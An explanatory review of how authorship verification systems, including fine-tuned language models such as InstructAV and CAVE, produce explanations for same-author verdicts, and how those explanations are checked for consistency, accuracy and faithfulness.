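# Explanations for Authorship Verification Decisions: Whether They Can Be Controlled and Whether They Help Human Reviewers

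## What authorship verification decides and what an explanation can show

Authorship verification is the task of deciding whether the same person wrote two texts, or two sets of texts. Computer systems do it by comparing writing style, and some now give reasons along with the answer. Suppose a university official has two essays, a verdict of "same author" from such a system, and a list of reasons, such as that both essays put commas in the same odd places and both start sentences with "Moreover". The official is the reviewer, the person who reads the decision and the explanation and makes the final judgement. At a minimum, the reasons perhaps entitle the reviewer to believe that the essays share the listed habits, which anyone can check by reading them. It is much less clear that the reasons make the verdict more likely to be right, or that the listed habits influenced the verdict at all.

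Authorship attribution, a related task, picks one author from a set of candidates. Kiefer, Leiter and colleagues (2026) argue in *GerAV*, a benchmark of German text pairs, that verification is closer to real forensic work, where investigators often have no list of candidates. Attribution from a closed list also returns a name even when the real author is not on it, while a verification system can answer "different authors" for every candidate. Many studies of explanations tested attribution, and an explanation that helps someone choose among a handful of names may not help them decide whether two texts share an author.

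### From a score to a verdict

A verification system usually starts by giving the pair a similarity score. In the standard setup, as Zeng, Alipoormolabashi and colleagues (2025), in *Residualized Similarity for Faithfully Explainable Authorship Verification*, describe it, a score above a chosen threshold means "same author" and a score below it means "different authors". A common choice of score is cosine similarity. The system turns each text into a list of numbers, $u$ and $v$, and computes

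$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

which runs from −1 to 1 and equals 1 when the two lists are proportional. Take a toy system that only counts commas and semicolons per hundred words. A text at (4, 1) and a text at (1, 4) get 8/17, or about 0.47. A text at (4, 1) and a text at (8, 2) get exactly 1, because cosine similarity depends on the proportions and ignores the overall amount.

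Someone has to choose the threshold score for a "same author" decision. For their baseline systems, Kiefer and colleagues used practice pairs to find the value that maximised the share of same-author pairs accepted plus the share of different-author pairs rejected. That rule treats a false match and a missed match as equally bad, which a prosecutor presumably should not do. Zeng and colleagues therefore let the threshold depend on which error the user would rather avoid. A pair that scores 0.62 can then be "same author" in one office and "different authors" in another, even though the texts are the same. A list of similarities explains, at best, why the score is high, but not why it was high enough for a "same author" decision.

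Researchers report the AUC to compare systems without choosing a threshold. The AUC is the area under a curve that plots correct acceptances against false ones as the threshold changes. It equals the probability that a random same-author pair scores higher than a random different-author pair, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The chance that a "same author" verdict is wrong depends on the threshold and on what share of the pairs the reviewer sees have a single author, so the AUC alone does not give it.

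### What each kind of system can offer as a reason

Some systems count function words such as "of" and "but", punctuation marks, and short runs of characters. Their decisions take little extra work to explain because they are based on these counts. Zeng and colleagues call a feature traceable if its value rests on evidence in the text that anyone can reproduce. Comma frequency is traceable, but "formality" is not, because reasonable readers can disagree about how formal a text is. *When Writing Style Drifts* (Kiefer, Balthes and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of this kind with more than 4,000 features. No reviewer will read that many counts, so someone has to choose which ones to show.

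Neural embedding systems do not use the counts. A neural network converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that have no readable meaning individually, and the system compares the two lists. A pair scores 0.8 because its lists point in similar directions, but knowing this doesn't help a reviewer understand the score. Any readable account has to come from a separate step after the decision (a post-hoc explanation), and Zeng and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees that such a step recovers what the network used.

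Large language models can also verify authorship, either prompted without further training or fine-tuned (trained further) on labelled pairs. Kiefer and colleagues asked several models whether two texts had the same author, and took the probability of "Yes" minus the probability of "No" as the score. A language model can also write out its reasons in ordinary language, and this text is called a rationale. Rationales are by far the most readable kind of explanation, but their connection to the decision is the most doubtful, since a fluent model can produce plausible reasons for either answer. Zeng and colleagues go further and hold that nobody can explain a language model's predictions faithfully. They take this as a premise, but experiments can test it.

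The best German verifier in the GerAV experiments is a fine-tuned language model that answers yes or no without giving reasons, which Kiefer and colleagues list among their limitations. When they told GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, to analyse the style of both texts before answering, it did worse than when they asked only the question. A single comparison on 480 pairs is weak evidence, but it does not support the idea that the model gets its answers right by spelling out the stylistic evidence.

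### Five properties that are easy to run together

An invented pair of texts makes the differences visible.

> Text A: I rang the landlord twice, the boiler is still off; nobody came. Honestly, I give up.
>
> Text B: We told the landlord in May, the heating never worked; nobody called. Honestly, what a joke.

A system returns "same author" with the explanation that both texts join two full clauses with a comma, put a semicolon before a short clause beginning with "nobody", and open the last sentence with "Honestly".

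This explanation is *consistent*, because all its parts agree with the verdict. It would be inconsistent if it had listed "I" against "we" as a sign of two different writers and given no evidence for a single writer. It is also *accurate to the texts*, because a reader can find each item in them. An explanation that mentioned exclamation marks would be inaccurate, because the texts contain none. Finally, it is *plausible*, meaning that a reader finds it convincing, though this varies with the reader. A linguist who knows how many angry people start a sentence with "Honestly" will find it less convincing than a tired administrator will.

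Suppose the system's training pairs came from people who kept posting about the same subject, so it learned to treat a shared subject as a sign of a shared author. Changing the punctuation in Text B and deleting "Honestly" leaves the score at 0.81. If the punctuation stays but the landlord and the heating become a bus driver and a timetable, the score drops to 0.42, below the threshold of 0.6. The verdict therefore depended on the shared subject. The explanation never mentions the landlord, so it is not *faithful*, meaning that it does not give the basis on which the model decided. The reviewer could not discover this from the page alone.

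Suppose instead that the system weighed both the semicolons and the subject. An explanation that named only the semicolons would be faithful in what it included but not *complete*, because it would omit something important to the decision. The person accused of writing Text B would want to know that the subject also influenced the decision.

A careful reviewer who has the two texts can check an explanation's consistency and accuracy unaided. Checking faithfulness and completeness requires access to the system, either to alter the input and run it again or to look at the internal computation. The literature also uses "faithful" in more than one sense. Zeng and colleagues use it for an explanation that represents the process behind the prediction. Ramnath, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *CAVE*, a system that writes structured rationales, at one point use it for agreement between the parts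 of a rationale and its verdict, which is only consistency.

None of the five properties makes a verdict correct. A system can base its verdict on semicolon use, report this faithfully and still be wrong, because many people use semicolons. But a faithful explanation lets the reviewer challenge the basis of the verdict. If it shows that the verdict rests on both writers complaining about their landlords, the reviewer can reject the verdict.

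### Who has to act on the verdict

Ramnath and colleagues write that judges, university officials and intelligence analysts need to know why a system reached its decision, and that nobody can make a legal assertion about disputed documents on the grounds that "a system said so". Kiefer and colleagues note that the German Federal Criminal Police Office uses author recognition when texts matter to a criminal case. Literary scholars use the same methods on books.

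These people want different things from an explanation. A university official has to put the case to a student, who may object that a cited feature, such as the use of "Moreover", is common to everyone on the course. An analyst with thousands of account pairs mostly needs to know which verdicts to check again. A literary scholar may care more about the features than the verdict. Forensic linguists differ by training. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) distinguishes a tradition of close reading for distinctive features from stylometry, which works with statistics such as function-word frequencies. A written rationale resembles the work of a close reader, while a table of counts resembles stylometry. Either kind of expert could test an explanation against their own reading, but could only accept or ignore a bare verdict of "same author".

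### How accurate verification is now

A reviewer who cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful can still rely on one thing, how often the system is right on similar texts. Older accuracy figures are a poor guide to this. In 2024 Ramnath and colleagues reported accuracies between 60.6% and 74.1% on three English collections where guessing would get 50%, but those results are now out of date.

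The GerAV benchmark contains over 400,000 pairs of German posts from Twitter and Reddit. Kiefer and colleagues score systems mainly by F1, which combines the share of "same author" verdicts that are correct with the share of same-author pairs the system finds. A perfect score is 1. Their best system, a fine-tuned version of Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, averages 0.83, while the best existing method reached 0.74. On the 480-pair sample, GPT-5 scored 0.08 lower than the fine-tuned model. This comparison does not cover later general-purpose models.

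The existing methods work much better on longer texts, with Kiefer and colleagues reporting an F1 of about 0.78 at 25 words and almost 1 at 900. The landlord texts, at 16 words each, would have been too short for the benchmark. F1 also drops by 0.06 on average across all the models when the two texts in a pair come from different topic areas. This suggests that the systems rely partly on content, which is a mild form of the landlord problem.

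A second German benchmark, AVShift, tests verification when the two texts come from different circumstances. Kiefer and colleagues collected stories, reviews and forum posts by the same people from one fan-fiction site, spanning 21 years, and fine-tuned the larger Gemma 4. F1, here averaged over both verdicts, was 0.89 on pairs of reviews, 0.80 on stories and 0.78 on forum posts. For a review paired with a forum post, the best score was 0.77, achieved by training on all the genres together and much better than earlier work on mixed genres would suggest. But when the researchers fixed every text at 500 words and cut the training sets to equal size, the mixed-genre scores fell to 0.67 or 0.68 and Gemma no longer outperformed the simpler methods. The good result seems to require a lot of varied training data, which a police force may not have for an unusual kind of text.

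A longer gap in time between two documents lowers the system's score more. On reviews written less than a year apart it scored 0.90, and on reviews nine to ten years apart it scored 0.69, with much of the decline already visible after the first year. Forum posts started lower and fell less, from 0.76 to 0.68. Each review figure rests on only 446 pairs, but the downward trend holds in all three genres. Kiefer and colleagues conclude that verification is reliable only for documents written fairly close together, which matters to an official comparing a first-year essay with a final dissertation. They also warn against calling style a fingerprint.

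Verification looks easier in English, where the same team got 0.90 on pairs of tweets, 0.88 on pairs of news articles and 0.87 on an article paired with a tweet. The language itself is probably not the reason, because these scores come from an existing collection that differs from the team's own in several other ways.

All these numbers also depend on which different-author pairs the testers chose. *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026) reports that this choice changed GPT-4's accuracy by 14.7 percentage points, while the choice of same-author users changed it by 5.5. In *AuthBench* (Huang, Zhang and Cardie, 2026), a test in ten languages, the best verifier has an AUC of 0.968. By default, the test pairs each text with every text in the pool by somebody else, so many of the pairs are presumably easy, such as a Korean news item and a Spanish poem.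 At the threshold where the rates of false matches and missed matches are equal, both are 7.6%. With 21,808 candidate texts, each query would therefore return about 1,650 false matches on average. When the same model ranked the candidates instead, it put a text by the right author in its top five for only about a quarter of the queries. An analyst who searches a large collection and then reads a persuasive explanation for one of the hits therefore has much less reason to trust that hit than the AUC suggests.

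Kiefer and colleagues' results give little evidence about whether AI-assisted writing is harder to verify. They found no sign that texts from 2023 to 2025 are systematically harder, and reviews from those years were the easiest, but they did not know which of the texts, if any, had involved an AI assistant.

Malik and Awan (2026), in *The Assistant Erased You*, ran a controlled test of this on attribution. They had a language model rewrite old human texts for clarity and professionalism, then used LUAR, an embedding model built for authorship, to identify the author. LUAR's accuracy fell from 81.5% to 15% on personal blogs with 50 candidates, and from 71.3% to about 19% on workplace email with 20 candidates. On news articles it barely changed, from 71% to 70%, because each journalist covered a fixed beat and the topic was enough to identify the author. Explaining those news attributions by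 sentence rhythm would be as unfaithful as the explanation about semicolons.

People who edit a machine's draft by hand do not fully remove its effect on the style. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), participants' edited texts were closer in style to other participants' edited texts than to their own unaided writing. A verifier that relies on style could therefore attribute two strangers' edited drafts to the same author, and one person's edited report and private email to different authors.

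## How systems control the content of an explanation

If someone asks a language model whether two texts share an author, and why, the question doesn't control which reasons the model gives, and it may well cite the subject matter. In *Can Large Language Models Identify Authorship?*, Huang, Chen and Shu (2024) gave GPT-4 two film reviews by the same person. GPT-4 answered that different people wrote them because one reviewed a horror film and the other a teen comedy, and it mixed up which was which.

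Researchers have tried to control the content of a model's explanations. Their methods range from listing topics in the prompt, which is the loosest, to training a model on thousands of explanations that all have the same form, which is the strictest.

### Listing features in the prompt

*Who Wrote it and Why?* (Hung, Hu and colleagues, 2023) presents PromptAV, a prompt that lists eight things to compare: punctuation, special characters and capitalisation, acronyms and abbreviations, writing style, expressions and idioms, tone and mood, sentence structure, and "any other relevant aspect". The model works through the list, then gives a score from 0 to 1 for how likely the texts are to share an author. The researchers wanted a score because models limited to yes or no answered "no" for most pairs.

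The researchers tested PromptAV with GPT-3.5 on 1,000 pairs of film reviews from IMDB62, a standard collection. Its accuracy was 58.7%, against 52.4% for chain-of-thought prompting, which here means adding "Let's think step by step" to the question. With two worked examples in the prompt, the figures were 66.7% and 59.5%. These are best-case figures, because the researchers chose the threshold that gave each method its highest accuracy on the test pairs themselves. PromptAV without examples did best at a threshold of 0.2, and its accuracy at 0.5 was 56.9%.

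The list influences the explanation but does not fully determine it. In the sample output that Hung and colleagues print, the model covers only five headings. It skips idioms, tone and sentence structure, and its fifth heading, vocabulary usage, is not on the list. The accuracy results also give little guidance on what the list should contain. A version with nine features scored 60.2% and one with twelve scored 57.2%, but with 1,000 pairs a gap of that size could easily be chance.

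Huang and colleagues' prompt, Linguistically Informed Prompting (LIP), lists features from forensic linguistics: phrasal verbs, modal verbs, punctuation, rare words, affixes, quantities, humour, sarcasm, typographical errors and misspellings. It also tells the model to disregard topic. The two film reviews show what each part of the prompt might contribute. When the prompt only told GPT-4 to analyse style and ignore topic, GPT-4 still cited Stephen King and the horror atmosphere as differences. When told to focus on grammar, it claimed that the second review had no parentheses, although that review has two pairs. With the full LIP list, it gave the right answer and cited humour, commas and asides in parentheses. In this example, naming the features worked when telling the model to ignore topic had not been enough. But the LIP explanation also included "occasional ellipses", which neither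 review contains. Listing a feature can lead the model to comment on it even when the texts offer no evidence for it.

That is one example, and the original tests of LIP used only 30 verification pairs from each of two collections, run three times. In those tests, accuracy generally rose as the prompt became more specific. *InstructAV* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tested LIP on 1,000 pairs from each of three collections. GPT-4-Turbo reached 73.2% on film reviews, 61.2% on tweets and 63.2% on Yelp reviews, while Llama-2-70B, a weaker model, never got above 55.4% with the same prompt. Kiefer and colleagues later reused LIP as their step-by-step prompt in German, and GPT-5 did worse with it than with the bare question. The list still controls what such a model writes about, but it may no longer improve the verdict.

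Huang and colleagues also varied the list of features, though only for attribution among ten bloggers. GPT-4-Turbo named the right author for 86.7% of the texts when the prompt listed all ten features, and for 46.7% to 76.7% in ten variations, one for each feature. They say each variation left out one feature. But they also call affixes and quantities crucial, and the variations for those two features scored highest, which makes sense only if each prompt named a single feature. The full list did best on either reading, but it is unclear which features account for that.

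Other lists come from specialists in a particular kind of text. For Latin, *Sui Generis* (2024) compared a plain prompt with one containing a short list of features that a domain expert drew from the scholarly tradition.

### Training on verdicts with explanations attached

A model may not follow its prompt, so Hu and colleagues fine-tuned smaller models on explanations written by ChatGPT. They gave ChatGPT pairs of texts with the true answer and asked it to explain, under eleven headings, why the texts had the same author or different authors. ChatGPT sometimes contradicted the answer it was given, so the researchers used a keyword search to remove those cases. They then trained the smaller models on 10,000 explained pairs from each collection.

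Retraining every number in a model with seven billion of them is expensive, so they used LoRA (low-rank adaptation). It leaves each original weight matrix $W_0$ alone and adds the product of two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that a layer with input $x$ computes

$$h = W_0x + BAx$$

Training changes only $B$ and $A$. If $W_0$ is 4,000 by 4,000, it has 16 million entries. At rank 8, $B$ is 4,000 by 8 and $A$ is 8 by 4,000, so together they have 64,000. Hu and colleagues trained 4.1 million numbers in total, about 0.06% of the model.

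The trained model follows its list of headings much more closely than a prompted model does. Human evaluators found all eleven headings in its explanations, compared with seven in PromptAV's. But training on a heading does not ensure that the model uses it as intended. One of the eleven headings is "characters style", which is listed near spelling and abbreviations. In one printed example, the model wrote about actors and their roles under that heading.

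The best version, built on Llama-2-7B, was right on 93.7% of film-review pairs, 74.5% of tweets and 69.3% of Yelp reviews. The same model trained on verdicts alone got 91.4%, 74.0% and 68.9%. Hu and colleagues conclude that learning to explain makes a model more accurate, and their two older models did gain more, one of them going from 59.0% to 74.4% on film reviews. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the explaining models were tested on pairs that had passed the keyword check, and pairs that ChatGPT could explain without contradicting itself may be easier. The film-review figure is probably too high as well. All 11,000 pairs come from 64 authors, so the model had presumably trained on other reviews by the people in the test.

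InstructAV also writes its verdict before its explanation. A language model generates each word based on the words before it, so the explanation cannot have influenced the verdict.

### CAVE fixes the form as well

Ramnath and colleagues wanted a model that an organisation could run on its own computers. Police forces and universities may not be free to send disputed documents to an online service, which could store them. Online models also charge for every word and can change their answers between runs, and providers sometimes retire them. A small local model avoids these problems, but the one they chose, Llama-3-8B, could not produce good structured explanations from a prompt alone. So they had a large online model, GPT-4-Turbo, write examples and trained Llama-3-8B to imitate them.

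The first step was a stricter prompt. It keeps PromptAV's eight aspects but asks for the answer in JSON, a text format in which every piece of content has a named field. There is one field per aspect. In each, the model writes a sub-explanation and ends it with an intermediate label, YES, NO or MAYBE, for whether the texts are similar in that respect. Two more fields hold a score from 0 to 1 and the verdict. Ramnath and colleagues print this example for two film reviews, in condensed form here:

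| Field | Sub-explanation | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | Similar marks, but Text 1 also has parentheses and hyphens | MAYBE |
| Special characters, capitalisation | Only Text 1 puts words in capitals for emphasis | NO |
| Acronyms, abbreviations | Neither text makes much use of them | YES |
| Writing style | Text 1 is personal, Text 2 detached | NO |
| Expressions, idioms | Both avoid colloquial ones | YES |
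| Tone, mood | Text 1 varies, Text 2 stays analytical | NO |
| Sentence structure | Text 1 mixes lengths, Text 2 is more uniform | MAYBE |
| Any other aspect | Text 1 is about the effect on the viewer, Text 2 about the plot | NO |

The score is 0.375 and the verdict is NO. The score equals the average of the eight fields if each YES counts as 1, each MAYBE as 0.5 and each NO as 0. The prompt doesn't ask for an average, and one example cannot show that the model calculates one, but a reader could easily assume that it does.

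Next, GPT-4-Turbo wrote two explanations for each of about 1,800 pairs from each of three collections: IMDB62, Blog-Auth (blog posts) and Fanfiction. This gave 3,400 to 3,600 explanations per collection. Ramnath and colleagues threw out those that broke the format or lacked a numerical score, and then those whose parts disagreed with the verdict. This left 2,354 for IMDB62, 2,724 for Blog-Auth and 2,159 for Fanfiction, where the filters removed 40%. The researchers describe no filter for wrong verdicts, so CAVE probably learned from some well-formed explanations that argued for the wrong answer.

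Finally, they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on the remaining data using LoRA at rank 128, which took about twelve hours. Because memory was limited, they used only the opening part of long documents in training. To save money, they gave GPT-4-Turbo at most 300 words of each Fanfiction text, so the Fanfiction explanations that CAVE imitates don't cover the rest of longer stories.

### What the fixed form costs in accuracy

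Each collection had a test set of 1,000 pairs of texts, and in half of the pairs both texts were by the same author. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts. "With examples" means the prompt included a few worked examples (few-shot prompting). The prompts for the other GPT-4-Turbo rows included none (zero-shot).

| System | IMDB62 | Blog-Auth | Fanfiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, chain of thought | 73.6 | 62.0 | 54.2 |
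| GPT-4-Turbo, PromptAV | 73.0 | 62.2 | 57.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, CAVE form | 67.6 | 57.7 | 52.2 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, CAVE form, with examples | 71.3 | 64.0 | 61.7 |
| Llama-3-8B trained on chain of thought | 65.7 | 64.6 | 60.5 |
| Llama-3-8B trained on PromptAV | 76.2 | 61.3 | 58.7 |
| CAVE | 74.1 | 60.6 | 62.6 |

GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy is 6.0, 4.3 and 2.0 points lower with the CAVE form than with chain of thought. Ramnath and colleagues attribute most of this drop to failures to follow instructions. Out of 1,000 answers for each collection, 47, 153 and 148 broke the required format, and another 59, 45 and 103 gave MAYBE as the final verdict. None of these could count as correct, because the scoring needs a readable YES or NO. If no answer falls into both groups, 106, 198 and 251 answers were unusable, far more than the 60, 43 and 20 correct answers that the form appears to lose. If coin flips had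 decided the unusable answers, accuracy would have been about 73%, 68% and 65%, which is level with chain of thought on film reviews and well above it on the other two collections.

The scores for free-form explanations are not fully reliable either. Chain of thought and PromptAV outputs have no separate verdict field, so the researchers searched them for a decimal number and used 0.5 as the threshold. In one printed example, PromptAV's output concludes that the texts have different authors and gives a confidence of 0.8 in that conclusion, but this was scored as "same author". Ramnath and colleagues found that this error explains some of the Blog-Auth pairs where PromptAV was marked correct and CAVE was wrong.

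A few worked examples remove nearly all the format failures. With them, GPT-4-Turbo in the CAVE form beats zero-shot chain of thought by 2.0 points on blogs and 7.5 on Fanfiction but trails it by 2.3 on film reviews. Nobody tested chain of thought with examples, so some of the gains may come from the examples rather than the form. The documents average about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), so including examples every time adds many tokens to each prompt.

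The last three rows are probably the best guide to how much the fixed form lowers performance, since all three systems are the same small model trained on different kinds of explanation. CAVE is 2.1 points behind the better of the other two on IMDB62, 4.0 behind on Blog-Auth and 2.1 ahead on Fanfiction. These are single runs, and the standard error of each figure is about 1.5 points. The other two models also had an advantage, because Ramnath and colleagues trained them only on explanations with correct verdicts. So once the model has learned a fixed form, using it lowers performance by at most a few points, and may well not lower it at all.

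Without task-specific training or examples, the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3-8B scored 36.7%, 38.8% and 45.5% in the CAVE form. These scores are below the 50% expected from random guessing, presumably because some of the model's outputs broke the format.

An office with private documents would want to train a model on public texts and then use it on those documents. CAVE trained on film reviews scored 59.9% on blogs and 61.2% on Fanfiction, almost as high as models trained for those collections. But CAVE trained on blogs scored only 45.3% on Fanfiction, so transfer between collections is unreliable.

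### What the form leaves open

CAVE controls which headings appear and in what order, and ensures that each has a comment and a label. A reviewer with fifty cases can therefore go straight to the punctuation field in each one.

Comments in this form can still be false. Ramnath and colleagues warn that some contain invented details and tell users to check everything against the documents.

It doesn't control how much each feature counts either. When the researchers check explanations automatically, they treat all eight features as equally important. In the example, the two writers get a YES because neither uses acronyms, and a rare misspelling that both shared would also get only a YES. A forensic linguist would give the misspelling more weight. The headings also overlap. "Personal against detached", "varied against analytical" and "effect on the viewer against plot" are arguably one observation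 about how the two reviews differ, but it appears under three headings and supplies three of the four NOs. A reader therefore sees more independent evidence than there is. Ramnath and colleagues suggest weighting the features separately for each pair of texts, but leave this to future work.

Topic can enter a CAVE explanation through the last field, "any other relevant aspect", which is broad enough to include it. Unlike LIP, the CAVE prompt has no instruction to ignore topic. In one case, CAVE's explanation described one text as dealing with technology and the other with societal issues, and labelled the field NO. Ramnath and colleagues say the label should have been MAYBE, because a difference in topic does not settle who wrote the texts. A reviewer can see the problem and cross the field out, but this does not remove the influence of topic from the verdict.

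### Reasons inherited from a teacher model

Ramnath and colleagues found no collection of human-written explanations for verification verdicts. CAVE and InstructAV therefore learned from a larger model, the teacher. A model trained this way picks up the teacher's habits along with its format. If GPT-4-Turbo treats a shared lack of acronyms as a sign that two documents share an author, CAVE will learn to do the same. Ramnath and colleagues worry most about social bias, such as an explanation that ties a writing style to a demographic group. They think their three document collections carry little risk of this, but a model trained on other documents might repeat the teacher's biases in a neat, official-looking form.

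The two projects differ in whether they gave the teacher model the correct answer. Hu and colleagues did, so every verdict in their training data is right. But when the given answer is "same author", the teacher argues for it by listing only similarities, including trivial ones such as both texts using standard spelling. The example explanation they showed ChatGPT even counts a shared interest in older television programmes as evidence of a single author. Hung and colleagues had used a similar method to produce the worked examples in PromptAV, giving GPT-4 a target score of 0.9 or 0.1 and having it write the steps leading to that score. Ramnath and colleagues withheld the answer so that the teacher would not write reasons to fit it, but as a result its verdicts are sometimes wrong. Withholding the answer seems better for human reviewers, who also want reasons that come before the conclusion,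 but it would be better still to discard the wrong verdicts afterwards.

Human experts could in principle replace the teacher. Hung and colleagues suggest that forensic linguists assess and curate the reasoning. Hu and colleagues are sceptical because this would be expensive and people are poor at analysing writing style. People in general may be poor at it, but this is much less obvious for trained linguists, and neither group tested it.

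### Attempts since CAVE

The 2026 work extends control in different directions, mostly on related tasks. *OBLIQ-Bench* (2026) has GPT-5.2 rank candidate texts by how likely they are to share an author with a given text. Like LIP, it controls content through the prompt, which rules out topic, names features to examine, such as sentence rhythm and hedging, and asks for one brief observation per candidate.

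*Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) puts measurements into the prompt. Ordinary software computes lexical, syntactic and readability features for both texts, and the language model is given these values when it compares the texts. A statement that one writer uses longer sentences can then be based on an actual count. Explanations are still only partly grounded in measurement, because the language model itself produces the semantic and overall style features, and nothing in the method forces it to report the counts correctly. The method matches texts to attribute them to an author.

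Ramnath and colleagues also proposed reinforcement learning, which would reward a model for sub-explanations that the documents support and so make it more likely to write them. The closest attempt so far appears to be *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which concerns a different question, whether a human or an AI wrote a text. In one of the methods it uses for comparison, a language model chooses the better of two explanations based on their clarity, relevance (whether the cited markers are in the text), usefulness, distinctiveness and coverage. A verifier trained on that kind of reward might cite fewer markers that are not in the text, but none of the five criteria covers faithfulness.

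## Checking an explanation against its verdict and against the texts

A short program can check whether the eight labels, the score and the verdict in a CAVE explanation agree. Checking whether the explanation's comments accurately describe the two texts takes more work, and Ramnath and colleagues asked people to do it.

### Counting the labels

Ramnath and colleagues call their automatic test CONS-R-L, short for consistency between rationale and label. Let $s$ be the score, and let $Y$, $N$ and $M$ be the numbers of YES, NO and MAYBE labels. An output passes if

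$$\text{verdict YES:}\quad s\ge 0.5\ \text{ and }\ Y+M>N$$

$$\text{verdict NO:}\quad s\le 0.5\ \text{ and }\ N+M>Y$$

Each MAYBE therefore counts in favour of whichever verdict the model gave.

The pair of film reviews in the previous section got two YES labels, four NO and two MAYBE, with a score of 0.375 and the verdict NO. The output passes because the score is below 0.5 and the six NO and MAYBE labels outnumber the two YES labels. With the verdict YES, it would fail both checks, because the score is too low and the four YES and MAYBE labels don't outnumber the four NO labels.

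A hypothetical output could have three YES, three NO, two MAYBE and a score of 0.5. The count is then 5 against 3 whether the verdict is YES or NO, and a score of exactly 0.5 is acceptable for both. The output passes with either verdict, so passing does not show which verdict the reasons support.

With eight labels, the counting rule in effect allows at most three labels against the verdict. An output with three YES labels, five MAYBE and no NO would pass with the verdict NO, as long as the score was no higher than 0.5. Four YES and four NO would fail with either verdict, but changing one of each to MAYBE would make the output pass with both.

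Such cases are probably uncommon. The accepted explanations that GPT-4-Turbo wrote as training material had average scores of 0.86 to 0.89 for YES verdicts and 0.18 to 0.33 for NO verdicts. MAYBE made up 16% to 22% of the labels counted in favour of a YES and 25% to 39% of those counted in favour of a NO. So the typical accepted explanation is not close to a tie, though NO verdicts depend more on the lenient rule that counts MAYBE in their favour.

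None of the rejected outputs had the verdict YES. Some had the verdict MAYBE, which always fails the check, and the rest had the verdict NO, with an average score slightly above 0.6 and about half their labels YES. GPT-4-Turbo's contradictions were thus all cases where the reasons leaned towards a single author but the verdict was NO. Removing the rejected outputs raised the share of YES verdicts in CAVE's training data, which may have affected its accuracy.

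### What near-perfect consistency shows

The table gives the share of outputs that passed CONS-R-L on each test set. All the systems used the CAVE form.

| System | IMDB62 | Blog-Auth | Fanfiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, no examples | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, with examples | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, no examples | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with examples | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
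| CAVE | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

CAVE scores 0.99 to 1.00, while GPT-4-Turbo, given no examples, scores 0.67 to 0.86. Much of that gap comes from GPT-4-Turbo's format failures and MAYBE verdicts. If none of those answers passed, excluding them raises GPT-4-Turbo's pass rates to about 96%, 91% and 89%.

The filters had removed every training explanation whose parts disagreed, so CAVE learned to end a form full of NOs with NO as part of the format, much as it learned to include a punctuation field. This has little to do with verification, and a model can do it even if it has badly misread the texts. With a few worked examples, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced consistent outputs 98% of the time on film reviews and 93% on Fanfiction, but its verdicts were right 53.8% and 48.1% of the time, which is close to chance. CAVE itself was wrong on about two in five blog pairs, and nearly all of those wrong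 verdicts came with consistent explanations.

A reviewer learns more from a failed consistency check than from a passed one. When Ramnath and colleagues applied the blog-trained CAVE model to Fanfiction, its accuracy was worse than chance and its consistency fell to 0.77. An organisation that saw such a drop on its own documents would have good reason to stop using the model on them, and could notice the drop without knowing the right answers.

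Ramnath and colleagues ask whether the labels are "faithful (overall) to the final label", by which they mean only that the labels agree with it. Eight invented comments could also have labels that agree with the final one. The researchers describe CAVE's explanations as post-hoc, with no account of how the model works internally.

Explanations without labels, such as PromptAV's, need a different test. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), a study of models that check computer code, gives each explanation and its verdict to another language model. That model classifies the explanation as consistent with the verdict, contradictory or unclear, and is told to ignore whether the code is correct.

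Perfect agreement between explanation and verdict is no longer unusual. *READER* (2026) presents a detector of AI-generated text whose explanations matched its verdicts in every example its developers evaluated. A separate classifier could also predict the verdicts from the explanations after the developers removed the words "AI" and "human". The developers stress that this measures alignment with the verdict.

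### Comparing the comments with the texts

For the human check, Ramnath and colleagues had three annotators examine CAVE's explanations for 150 pairs, 50 from each collection. The annotators judged whether the details mentioned in each comment are in the texts, whether the comment's description is correct (a text described as informal should be informal), and whether the comment fits its own label. The table shows how many of the 150 pairs had the approval of all three annotators.

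| Field | Details | Correctness | Label fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | 63 | 103 | 125 |
| Special characters, capitalisation | 87 | 116 | 136 |
| Acronyms, abbreviations | 110 | 124 | 135 |
| Writing style | 136 | 137 | 145 |
| Expressions, idioms | 130 | 137 | 138 |
| Tone, mood | 140 | 138 | 145 |
| Sentence structure | 126 | 133 | 141 |
| Any other aspect | 142 | 127 | 120 |
| All 1,200 comments | 77.8% | 84.6% | 90.4% |

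The shortfalls count every comment that at least one annotator did not fully approve. Ramnath and colleagues read them as error rates, writing that CAVE invents details in 22.2% of cases, but the figures don't establish that, because annotators could also answer that only some of the details were right or that they did not know. A comment that lists five punctuation marks and gets one wrong therefore counts the same as a comment with nothing true in it. Depending on how many annotators objected each time, the average annotator approved the details of between 78% and 93% of the comments. Unanimous approval doesn't prove accuracy either, since all three annotators can fail to notice that a long text has no semicolons.

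Still, 63 out of 150 for punctuation is very low, and on film reviews it was only 15 out of 50. The annotators often found that CAVE cited parentheses or ellipses that were not in the texts. One explanation also credited both writers with colloquial phrases that all came from the same text, and another classed the misspelling "relly" as a capitalisation habit. Elsewhere CAVE took the absence of acronyms as a sign of formal tone, although the text was informal.

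Ramnath and colleagues suggest that language models are bad at handling features that depend on single characters. That fits the table, where punctuation and special characters do worst on details. But vague comments are also harder to fault, because it is difficult to show that a text is not "reflective", while a quick search can show that it has no parentheses. The high figures for tone and writing style are therefore weak evidence that those comments deserve more trust. Reviewers should check the punctuation comments, which takes a few seconds with a word processor's search function.

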